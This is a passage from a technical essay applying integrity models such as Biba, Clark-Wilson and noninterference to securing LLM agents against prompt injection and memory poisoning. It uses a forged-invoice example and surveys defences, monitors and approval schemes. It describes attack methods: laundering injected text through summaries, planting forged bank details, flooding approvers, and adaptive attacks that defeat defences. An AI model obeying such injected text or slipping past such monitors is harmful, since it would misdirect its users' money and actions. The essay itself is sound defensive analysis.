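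The main example is a forged invoice with the line "use this bank account for all future payments". The agent summarises the invoice into memory and, weeks later, retrieves the summary to make a payment. The summary still counts as Evidence, even if it reads like the agent's own notes, and the monitor refuses the payment because the payee traces back to that summary.

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of an agent's state, could bring back memory that the user has since rejected, and Biba's rules don't cover this problem. ClawMMU gives every item a counter that goes up by one when the owner revokes or corrects the item, and derived items record the counters of all their sources. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, its counter goes from 0 to 1. The summary derived from it still records 0, so at the next retrieval the monitor no longer accepts the summary's stored label. ClawMMU keeps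 the current counters outside the checkpoints, so restoring a checkpoint cannot roll them back.

ClawMMU is more lenient than the low-water mark when the agent acts. It checks where each sensitive argument came from and doesn't block every payment after an untrusted read. The assistant could therefore pay Harrow Paper after reading its email, provided the account and any other checked argument came from sources with enough authority. But Hu and colleagues give up control over the decision to act, so an email could still prompt an unwanted payment if the payment's arguments came from approved sources. For standing permissions, such as paying the rent every month, they return to the full low-water mark. If any untrusted text has entered the context, the permission lapses and the owner must approve the exact payment. Approval is also an imperfect safeguard because, as *PerMIT* (2026) acknowledges,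 text on the screen can influence the user's next input, which the system treats as trusted.

These designs depend on labels that survive every transformation. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, lists three ways to launder untrusted text: the agent paraphrases it into a note, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm one another. Louck's system fixes an item's authority by its origin when it is written, and treats anything derived from an untrusted item as untrusted. Only two independent trusted sources, or the user's approval of the specific action, can lift the restriction. A model checker explored all 3,270 reachable states of a small version, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found none in which laundered text authorized an action. *MemLineage* (2026) protects the labels by including them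 in each entry's digital signature, so an attacker with access to the store cannot relabel an entry undetected.

### The cost in finished work

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how such rules affect task completion by running the same agent with and without them. Their planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. If the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planner sees a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. With the information-flow checks on, attacks on AgentDojo stopped succeeding, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version with several requests in a row. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the integrity checks, which reject any plan that passes untrusted results to a more trusted action. Many of the rejected plans were legitimate, because paying a bill or replying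 to a customer means acting on what an outsider wrote. Zhou and colleagues saw a smaller but similar drop in their worst-case test, where the policy cut the tasks completed with Claude Opus 4.7 from 523 to 351 out of 735.

The loss of legitimate function can be much greater when the rule is applied to an agent's memory. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Louck's rule and their own system on requests to remember something and use it later. Without any defence, four models answered between 72% and 80% of these requests with the remembered content. Under Louck's rule they did so for only 2% to 10%, although attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Louck reports no such loss, but tested the rule on a benchmark where trusted sources could corroborate the outside information.

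SAFE-Mem also gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs, but it checks what each request needs before withholding anything. A claim from a web page can be used to answer a question about the page's contents, but not as the user's own preference or as permission to act. With this distinction, and a rule that lets users explicitly adopt a claim, the four models answered 83% to 86% of the requests, and attacks succeeded 1.5% to 6.2% of the time. An assistant built this way could tell the manager that Harrow Paper's email contains a request for £2,100 and leave her to decide whether the firm owes it.

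## Can Clark-Wilson transactions and separation of duty govern tool calls?

Biba's strict rules keep the assistant from paying Harrow Paper once it has read an email from outside. Human bookkeepers pay bills because of such emails every day. Their accounts mostly stay accurate because a bookkeeper can change the ledger only through set procedures and somebody else checks the result. David Clark and David Wilson based their 1987 model on these two practices. It controls which programs may change protected data and who may run them, whatever else those programs have read.

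### The model and its nine rules

Clark and Wilson's paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, uses the term constrained data items (CDIs) for the data that an integrity policy protects. All other data, including anything a user types at a keyboard, are unconstrained data items (UDIs). A transformation procedure (TP) is a program that takes the CDIs from one valid state to another, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching every debit with a credit. An integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks that the CDIs are in a valid state when it runs.

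In the invoice example, the ledger and the approved supplier list are constrained items, and the email is unconstrained. The payment tool is a transformation procedure, and reconciling the ledger with the bank statement is a verification procedure. The manager's typed request is also unconstrained, although it carried the label T in earlier sections, because Clark and Wilson trust users to run certain procedures but don't assume that what they type is correct.

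Certification rules (C) set out what a person must establish about the programs and permissions, and enforcement rules (E) set out what the system must check or maintain as it runs.

| Rule | Requirement | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Every IVP correctly establishes whether the CDIs are valid | Reconciliation would reveal a ledger that disagrees with the bank |
| C2 | Every TP takes valid CDIs to valid CDIs, and a list names the CDIs it may change | The payment tool may change the ledger but not the supplier list |
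| C3 | The permissions in E2 separate duties | Nobody can both add a supplier and pay it |
| C4 | Every TP writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what it did | The log shows who paid what, and when |
| C5 | A TP that takes a UDI makes a valid change or none, for every possible value of the UDI | The payment tool rejects whatever it can't turn into a valid payment |
| E1 | Only a TP listed for a CDI may change it | The assistant can't edit the ledger file directly |
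| E2 | Each user may run only the listed TPs on the listed CDIs | The manager may pay suppliers, but a warehouse clerk may not |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a TP | The manager logs in |
| E4 | Only a certifier may change these lists, and no certifier may run what they certify | Whoever certifies the payment tool can't make payments with it |

Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice of levels cannot express this policy on its own. A level determines whether someone may read or write an item, but a business also needs to control how they change it. For example, a clerk may be allowed to record a payment but not to enter an arbitrary balance in the ledger. E2 therefore permits a user to run a specific program on specific data, a rule that comparing two levels can't express.

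Businesses also depend on outside data. Copying an invoice total into the ledger is a flow from U to T, so under Biba's strict policy the program that does it would need an exemption. C5 provides a test for which programs should be exempt, which the lattice lacks. A larger lattice, with a separate category for each procedure and type of data, could imitate some of the other rules, but somebody would still have to certify the exempt programs.

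### A rule about every possible input

C5 can be written as a formula. Let V(s) mean that the constrained data are valid in state s, and let f(s, u) be their state after the procedure has run on the unconstrained input u. Then C5 requires:

for every u, and every s such that V(s):  V(f(s, u))

Rejecting the input satisfies the rule, because it leaves s unchanged.

If a developer treats the model and the payment call as one transformation procedure that takes in an email and outputs a payment, certifying it requires showing that no email can lead to an invalid payment. Testing can't show this, just as no benchmark can show that every attack fails. C5 doesn't permit even rare failures, and nobody can yet derive such a guarantee from a large model's weights. Because of sampling, the model may also respond differently to the same email next time, so passing a test doesn't certify the procedure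 even for the email tested.

The developer can avoid the problem by drawing the boundary elsewhere. If the model's output counts as one more unconstrained item, only the tool that receives it needs certifying:

```
pay(supplier, invoice_no, amount):
    account = approved_list[supplier]             (reject if missing)
    due     = ledger.owed(supplier, invoice_no)   (reject if missing or zero)
    reject unless amount = due
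    send due to account, then update the ledger and the log
```

A reviewer can check these lines for every possible argument, because a supplier is either on the list or not, and an amount either equals the debt or doesn't. The tool doesn't take an account number as an argument, so no text can make it pay into the stranger's account. It also rejects the £2,100 total if the ledger's £1,200 came from the firm's own order and delivery records. If the assistant had entered the debt from the invoice email, the tool would compare the email's total with itself and pay.

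*Agenra* (2026) applies the same idea to tool calls in general. The application installs rules for the user's task, and a small core checks each call against them before it runs. The core's functions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics and software. The design assumes the agent may deliberately propose forbidden calls. But it still depends on the application to classify its sources correctly and issue approvals properly, and on the tools to do only what they declare.

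Even a perfectly certified tool leaves the attacker some influence. Suppose the manager is holding back the £1,200 over a disputed delivery, and a stranger's email persuades the assistant to pay it. The ledger stays valid and the money goes to the right account, so the payment satisfies C5, yet an outsider caused it. E2 doesn't prevent this if the assistant runs with the manager's permissions. To stop the payment, the firm would have to record the dispute as constrained data and have the tool check it.

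Many other tools have no useful condition for code to check. Code can check that a payment matches a debt, but almost any text is a valid email, even if it contains a false promise to a customer. The Clark-Wilson rules therefore suit tools that change structured records much better than tools that send free text.

### Proposer, approver and certifier

Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duty to keep records consistent with the world outside the computer. In their purchasing example, different people authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. A false invoice fails unless someone has also recorded a matching order and delivery, so fraud requires several people to collude. Rule E4 applies the same principle to software by forbidding the person who certifies a procedure from running it.

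Under separation of duty, the assistant proposes a tool call, somebody else approves it, and a third party has certified the tool. Coding agents easily break this arrangement, because an agent that writes, tests and runs a script has certified its own program. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, includes a pattern that separates these jobs. The agent that builds a program can't run it. A second agent runs the program and can't change it, because the runtime identifies it by a digest, a fingerprint of its exact bytes. Developers can skip this pattern, but L3M always prevents an agent from granting itself permissions.

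*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) extends separation of duty to evidence. Tests written by the agent that built the software are never sufficient evidence on their own, and that agent's control loop may not start, configure or stop the verifier. The verifier may not repair the defects it finds, because it would then become a second builder.

Telling a model to ask for approval doesn't provide an independent approver. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), three models given that instruction still permitted more than three-quarters of the dangerous operations. Jing's design has a policy gate made of ordinary code decide, separate from the planner, the executor and the auditor. Jing also cites a warning that agents can route approvals through one another, in effect approving their own requests.

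Independent validators seem to be rare. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 published artifacts on AI agents, and although many mentioned critics, judges or reviewers, only four clearly showed that the validator was independent. Human approval, the obvious remedy, also has limits. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that flooding attacks succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver, even when each approval covered one exact call.

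### Does a second model count as a second party?

Many systems have a second model approve what the first one proposes. How much this helps depends on how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

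p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. This rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. If the second checker repeats all of the first one's mistakes, both accept 10%, and the second check adds no protection.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations in open-weight models. They are averages for pairs from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26). The measurements used probes, simple classifiers that label claims as true or false from a model's internal activations. Mixing families barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would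 have to measure a particular pair rather than rely on the models coming from different companies.

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with that correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The correct answers were majority votes among 100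 people on sentences that people often dispute, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

Models also fail together in mathematics, which avoids that complication. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the result suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often a whole panel fails.

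Better accuracy doesn't make models more independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one-third by chance, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. People also share mistakes, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

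None of these experiments included an attacker trying to fool both models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which each of the 13 models tested fell to some attacks. The attacks that had beaten the most robust model also worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time.

A second model is therefore a useful filter but not a second party in Clark and Wilson's sense, especially if it reads the same email as the first. It is more independent if it receives only the manager's request, the ledger and the proposed payment, because the stranger's text then can't reach it directly. But comparing those three inputs is simple enough for the ordinary code above, which C5 allows a reviewer to certify.

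### Holding back the effects of a whole task

Each call in a task can be acceptable while the sequence is harmful. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the example of an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Their system, Cordon, makes the whole task one transaction. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, and messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each action depended on. The effects become real only under this condition:

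commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. The outward effects E must still be waiting, and Cordon must be able to undo the writes W and deletions D. If validation fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox. In the invoice example, Cordon would hold the payment to the stranger's account, along with a record that the account number came from an email. A policy requiring the account to be on the approved list would then block the payment.

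Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a cleanup command that deleted far too many files. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Existing defences, adapted for the test, stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything became permanent. In a separate test of undoing failed work, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials, compared with 12 using Git's reset and clean commands.

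Cordon made little difference to the agent's scores on ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, and 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. In the 45 risky workflows, approving every flagged action raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

The 45 workflows are fixed scenarios, so the perfect score doesn't measure how Cordon handles attackers who study its policy and adapt. Cordon can't contain plugins whose effects it can't observe, and it can't recall a payment after releasing it. Holding actions back also rules out some tasks. An assistant can't ask Harrow Paper a question and use the reply in the same transaction, because the question is still in the outbox. Like C2, Cordon also depends on somebody defining what counts as valid. It would release the £2,100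 payment under a policy that checks the account but not the debt.

### Two independent sources

TMA-NM, Louck's memory system from the previous section, applies separation of duty to evidence. An agent that has stored the stranger's note about Harrow Paper's new account can pay into that account without asking the user only after two independent trusted sources, such as the firm's supplier registry and the bank, have confirmed the account number.

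Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no upstream data in common. Being different programs is not enough, and two models that had read the same email would fail this test.

Across eight models, undefended agents carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of those that disguised the text's source. With TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts succeeded in any of the four attack conditions, and every legitimate action with enough confirmation went ahead. In a related experiment, Louck removed the rule that lets two sources restore authority. Attacks still failed, but the share of useful work completed fell from 96% to 77%. The security came from refusing to act on untrusted memory, and the two-source rule recovered legitimate work that this refusal would have blocked.

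Louck also tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources, comparing a monitor that simply counts confirmations with one that counts sources under the same administration only once:

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success, simple count | Attack success, shared administration counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two with shared administration | 2 | 67% | 0% |
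| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The stricter count works only if the monitor has a record of which sources depend on each other. Without one, it would not detect that two registries run by different companies both copied from a third. TMA-NM must also identify which stored item supplied the value in a tool call. Some of Louck's experiments did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Louck proposes attaching authority to each value as it moves through the system, but has not built this.

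Louck hasn't measured how often two independent sources exist for everyday actions. A small firm may have only its own supplier list, which still holds the old account when a supplier really changes banks. The manager would then have to confirm the new account number herself, preferably by calling Harrow Paper on a phone number that didn't come from the email.

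## Why can a model that reads untrusted text not satisfy noninterference?

Biba's rules and the Clark-Wilson rules both describe mechanisms, such as which program may write to the ledger. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects to defining security through rules about access. Such rules give no guidance where their mechanism falls short, and it is easy to build an obviously insecure system that follows them exactly. Noninterference specifies whose actions must not affect whose results and leaves the mechanism open, so one can test any system against it, including one that contains a language model.

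### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat a system as a state machine. It has a set of users, a set of commands, a set of states with a fixed starting state, and two functions:

```
do(s, u, c)    the next state, after user u gives command c in state s
out(s, u)      what user u sees in state s
```

Both are ordinary functions, so the same commands from the same starting state always lead to the same outputs. A run is a sequence w of (user, command) pairs. We write ⟦w⟧ᵤ for what user u sees after the machine processes w.

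The purge function P_G(w) deletes from w every pair whose user belongs to a group G and keeps the rest in order. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ

Users in G′ therefore see exactly what they would have seen if nobody in G had ever touched the machine.

For the invoice, let G′ contain only the bank, which receives the firm's payment orders, and let G be everyone else outside the firm who can send it email. One comparison is then:

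```
w       =  (stranger, "we have changed banks")  (manager, "pay the Harrow Paper invoice")
P_G(w)  =                                       (manager, "pay the Harrow Paper invoice")
```

The bank must receive the same order in both runs. But G also includes Harrow Paper. If the genuine invoice is the only outside email, the definition compares a run in which the invoice arrived with one in which it didn't, and the assistant must send the bank the same order in both.

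Noninterference is usually applied to secrecy, where G contains the people who handle secrets. But Goguen and Meseguer's first example is naturally read as an integrity property. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use them to change what the user reads from the file. Ivan classes the model as an integrity model but notes that Goguen and Meseguer never define integrity.

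In the integrity version, G is the source of the untrusted input and G′ receives the protected output. Noninterference is then equivalent to invariance, which requires that swapping one set of emails for another not change the payment. If two runs differ only in their emails, purging the emails leaves the same sequence of inputs. Noninterference requires each run to produce the same payment as the purged run, so the two payments must be the same. Conversely, invariance implies noninterference because purging the emails is the same as swapping them for an empty mailbox.

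The definition also depends on where the run begins. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, lists the implicit assumption that the initial state contains no sensitive information. For integrity, the matching assumption is that the initial state contains no text from an attacker. An agent with persistent memory can break this assumption. If a stranger's note entered the memory last week and the analysis starts today, the purge does not remove the note. The assistant could pay the stranger in both runs and still satisfy the equation. The analysis must either start before the first untrusted text arrived or treat the memory as another untrusted input.

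### The step at which an agent fails

The definition concerns whole sequences of commands, which makes it hard to check directly. Goguen and Meseguer later proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces it to conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version, the analyst first groups together the states that look identical to the protected observer. Three conditions are then enough for noninterference:

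1. Two states in the same group give the observer the same output.
2. Any action takes two states in the same group to two states that also share a group.
3. An action by someone who must not interfere leaves the state in the group it was in.

An agent's state includes its context, so the program changes that state when it appends the stranger's email. If the analyst puts the contexts with and without the email in the same group, the first condition requires the same payment from both. A language model doesn't guarantee this, because its next-token probabilities depend on everything in the context. If the analyst puts the two contexts in different groups, the third condition fails as soon as the program appends the email.

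Ordinary software can avoid this problem. A mail program can store the email in a variable that the payment code never reads, so an analyst can group the program's states by the variables that the payment code does read. A model's single context is not divided into separate variables like this.

### Why a useful summary must fail

A language model assigns probabilities to outputs, so the natural version of the condition for a model compares probabilities. Let t be the trusted text in its context, such as the manager's request, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts. For every output y, every t, and all u and u′, the condition is:

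P(y | t, u) = P(y | t, u′)

Suppose the manager asks for a summary of an email. Email u is a bill for £1,200, and email u′ says that Harrow Paper's office is closed on Friday. The conflict follows in four steps:

1. Let A be the set of acceptable summaries of u, and A′ the set of acceptable summaries of u′. No text is an acceptable summary of both emails, so the sets don't overlap.
2. If the condition holds, the model has the same distribution Q over outputs whichever email it reads.
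3. Since A and A′ don't overlap, Q(A) + Q(A′) ≤ 1. Averaged over the two emails, the model is right at most half the time.
4. With n emails, no two of which share an acceptable summary, the n probabilities still add up to at most 1. The average success rate is then at most 1/n.

The output of a model that satisfies noninterference cannot depend on the untrusted text. Across a hundred invoices with different totals, such a model therefore reports the correct total at most 1% of the time on average. It could do equally well by naming one of the totals every time without reading the invoices.

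This proof uses no facts about neural networks and applies equally to a human clerk or a ten-line script, so better training can't remove the conflict.

Relaxing the condition slightly doesn't help either. The total variation distance, which also set the limit on judging text of unknown authorship, is:

TV(P, P′) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − P′(y)|

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any single event. Let p be the probability of an acceptable summary when the model reads u, and p′ the probability when it reads u′. After reading u, the model produces a summary in A′ with probability at most 1 − p. Switching to u′ can raise that probability by at most the distance, so p′ ≤ 1 − p + TV, or:

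p + p′ ≤ 1 + TV

If a summariser is right 99% of the time on both emails, the distance is at least 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, so a good summariser is almost as far from invariance as a system can be.

Noninterference for secrecy has a similar problem. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's free times. Noninterference would require that nothing the sender receives depends on the calendar, so the assistant could never give a useful answer.

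### Protecting only the payment

The firm could avoid the conflict over summaries by labeling the summary on the manager's screen untrusted and requiring invariance only for payments. The proof doesn't rule out a system whose summaries vary with the mail while its payments stay the same.

Whether this works depends on where the payment details come from. If the amount appears only in the invoice email, the earlier argument applies, because a correct payment has to vary with the invoice. But the assistant can take the account number from the approved list, so it could choose the same account whatever the mailbox contains.

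A model that has read the mailbox can't guarantee noninterference. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe in *GIF* that any input token may influence any output token, and they conclude that noninterference is too strong a target for agents built on language models. It would require the effects of every possible email on the probability of every payment to cancel out exactly. That is mathematically possible, but ordinary training doesn't enforce it, and testing can't confirm it for every email.

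Keeping the email out of the context that chooses the account, as Willison's design does, is much more reliable. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) can prove a form of noninterference for programs that call language models because they label everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. The theorem lets those outputs vary freely and covers only the outputs that remain trusted.

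### Two mailboxes and one payment

We can illustrate what the distance measures with invented numbers. The manager has asked the assistant to pay Harrow Paper £1,200, and the model is about to choose its next step. In one run, the mailbox contains only the genuine invoice, and in the other, it also contains the stranger's notice about a new bank account.

| Next step | Invoice only | Invoice and notice | Difference |
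|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the approved account | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| Pay the stranger's account | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Ask the manager | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.221 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the last column:

TV = ½ (0.250 + 0.029 + 0.221) = 0.250

Noninterference requires a distance of 0, so this model does not satisfy it. But the notice makes the model pay the stranger only 3% of the time. Most of the distance comes from the model asking the manager more often, which is what the firm would want after a suspicious notice. If better training taught the model to ask every time it saw such a notice, the distance would rise to 0.951 even though no money would go to the stranger.

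The distance limits the damage, because the notice can't raise the probability of any event by more than 0.25, but the distance doesn't distinguish a harmful change from a sensible one. A small distance can still be unsafe. A stranger who could try 50 times, with an independent 3% chance of success each time, would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Randomness is a separate obstacle

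The randomness of language models causes a separate problem from this conflict, one that computer scientists solved in the 1990s.

Suppose an assistant never opens its email and confirms each payment with either "Paid" or "Done", chosen at random. The email can't influence it, but the same sequence of commands can produce two different outputs, so ⟦w⟧ᵤ has no single value and the 1982 equation is not well defined. An analyst who compared one run with an email and one without might see "Paid" in one and "Done" in the other, and wrongly conclude that the email had interfered.

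One fix is to require only that changing the untrusted input not change which outputs are possible, even if it changes how often they occur. The imaginary assistant satisfies this possibilistic version, since "Paid" and "Done" are both possible whatever is in the mailbox.

Unfortunately, almost every language model passes too. A model computes a score zᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

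pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at any temperature above zero, as Štorek and colleagues note for the standard case of T = 1. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Every response up to the length limit is therefore possible after any email, and the set of possible outputs never changes. An assistant would satisfy the definition even if it paid the stranger 999 times in 1,000 after reading the notice and once in a billion times otherwise.

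In practice, many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, so the set of possible outputs can change with the untrusted text. Possibilistic noninterference then rules out some influence, but which influence it rules out depends on the cut-off. An email that raises a bad token's probability from just below the cut-off to just above it counts as interference, while one that raises it from just above the cut-off to near certainty doesn't.

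The better fix is to compare probabilities. Gray (1992) built a general model of probabilistic systems and defined security for it based on Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. This was necessary because, as Gray and Syverson (1998) explain in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, a probabilistic system could satisfy many of the existing definitions and still leak secrets by changing the probabilities of its outputs.

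They divide the world outside the system into a side that holds secrets and a side that must not learn them. Take any two ways, A and A′, in which the outside world might behave that differ only on the secret side. Every event e that the other side can observe must then have the same probability in both cases:

μ_A(e) = μ_A′(e)

For integrity, the secret side becomes the people who write untrusted emails, and the observing side becomes the bank. Gray and Syverson explain the condition in terms of knowledge, as requiring that the observing side could state the probability of any output before it arrives. In the invoice example, the condition means that somebody who knew every trusted input could give the probability of each payment without opening the mailbox.

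The events include the times at which outputs appear and the absence of an output at a given moment. If a long email delays the payment by a second and the bank can detect the delay, the email has interfered, even though the amount and account are correct.

Gray and Syverson described this standard as an ideal, and considered real systems too complex to meet it and still work adequately. They expected practical verification to use definitions that allow a limited flow of information.

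The probabilistic version handles the imaginary assistant correctly, because "Paid" and "Done" are equally likely whatever the mail contains. The summariser still fails it, because the probabilities of its outputs have to change with the email.

Removing the randomness doesn't help the summariser either. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Ignoring ties and small numerical differences between runs, its output is then a function f(t, u), and the 1982 definition applies unchanged. Garby and colleagues prove that their probabilistic definition, which tolerates differences in whether a program finishes, also reduces to the standard deterministic one when the model is deterministic. But noninterference then requires f(t, u) = f(t, u′), so the summariser would have to give every email the same summary, which would make it useless.

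Setting the temperature to zero can decrease or increase an email's influence. In the payment example, if each next step is a single choice, the model at temperature zero pays the approved account with either mailbox, so the distance falls from 0.25 to 0. If another notice gives the three steps probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, paying the stranger becomes the most likely step. With sampling, the distance from the invoice-only run is then 0.5. At temperature zero it is 1, because the model pays the stranger every time.

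### What injection tests measure

Developers usually measure resistance to prompt injection by running a model against a set of attacks and counting how many succeed. Anthropic includes such tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's evaluations. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents in 129 test scenarios. It also reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

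A browser agent that scores zero still reads web pages and reports what they contain, so its outputs vary with the pages. It doesn't satisfy invariance, and it doesn't need to in order to resist every attack in the test. The two claims are:

```
injection rate:   the average of P(attacker's goal | t, u) over the texts u in the test
invariance:       P(y | t, u) = P(y | t, u′)  for every output y and all texts u and u′
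```

Invariance covers every outcome and every possible text, while the injection rate measures only one kind of bad outcome on a finite list of texts. If a model satisfied invariance, no text, tested or not, could make the attacker's goal more likely. An injection rate of zero doesn't imply invariance, or even the weaker and more useful claim that every possible text gives the attacker only a tiny chance of success.

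Observing no successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a small nonzero success rate. If the scenarios were independent random samples of the attacks the agent will meet in use, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. The upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 2.3%.

Real attackers can study a defence and keep whatever works, rather than sampling attacks at random. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat twelve published defences. Dongol notes that one of these was spotlighting, which marks untrusted content so that the model can identify where instructions came from. Researchers had already evaluated spotlighting on benchmarks of known attacks. Those results could be accurate for the benchmark attacks and still provide little evidence of how spotlighting performs against an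 attacker who adapts.

Injection rates also depend heavily on the setup. According to VentureBeat, the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 reports that 31.5% of individual attempts against its browser agent succeeded without additional safeguards. With safeguards the rate was 0.5%, and with the model's extended reasoning also turned off, it was zero across all 129 environments. Counting the environments in which at least one attempt succeeded is a stricter measure than counting individual attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is even harder to compare because it covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reports a robustness score where higher is better.

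The rates are still useful for choosing between models that took the same test. A firm has good reason to prefer a model with a rate of 2.0% on the Gray Swan test to one with a rate of 5.5%. But neither figure is an upper bound on the chance that the most effective possible email would make the assistant pay a stranger.

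## What can be proved about the program around the model?

A useful summariser cannot satisfy noninterference, but we can still prove properties of the ordinary code around the model, which decides what the model reads and what happens to its output. These proofs treat the model as an arbitrary function or an arbitrary source of random text, so they don't assume it behaves well.

The main argument is short. Suppose the program gives every response the join of the labels on everything the model read. Let h(t, u) be the text the model receives when the trusted inputs are t and the untrusted inputs are u. A response labelled T comes from a context that contains only trusted text, so swapping one set of emails for another leaves that context the same:

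h(t, u) = h(t, u′), so P(y | h(t, u)) = P(y | h(t, u′))

Any model satisfies the second equation, because it receives the same text in both cases. If the response is labeled U, the proof places no limit on its content, and the program has to keep the response from influencing protected actions.

A complete proof must also cover the rest of the program. For example, an email could determine whether the program queries the model, or make the program stop before it pays. Published systems differ in how much of this influence they track, and in whether anyone has proved that the tracking works.

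### FIDES pays the invoice

Costa and colleagues built the agent FIDES on their labelled loop. To keep the context trusted, FIDES hides any tool result whose label would raise the context's label. It stores the result and its label in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context.

The invoice then takes five steps:

1. The manager's request enters the context, which has the label T. The model asks to read Harrow Paper's email.
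2. The program fetches the email. Its body has the label U, so the program stores it as `#read_email_0.body` and adds only that name to the context, which stays at T.
3. The model looks up Harrow Paper in the approved list. The list is trusted, so the account number enters the context.
4. The model calls `query_llm`, a tool that sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model. The answer, £1,200, goes into `#query_llm_0` with the label U.
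5. The model requests a payment to the approved account, with `#query_llm_0` as the amount. The program fills in the number and labels each part of the call.

```
send_payment    T    (the choice of tool)
  account       T    (from the approved list)
  amount        U    (from the email)
```

Costa and colleagues' standard policy for consequential actions requires T on the tool and on every argument, so the monitor refuses this payment. They also describe a looser policy for a messaging tool, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message. A similar policy for payments would require a trusted account but allow an untrusted amount. The assistant could then pay the £1,200, and the stranger could not redirect the money.

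The model can read a hidden value by calling another tool, `inspect`. If it opens the email this way, the whole context becomes U, and both policies block any later payment it requests. FIDES can also make exceptions for very short answers, such as yes or no, because an attacker can convey little through them.

### Secrets and integrity in FIDES

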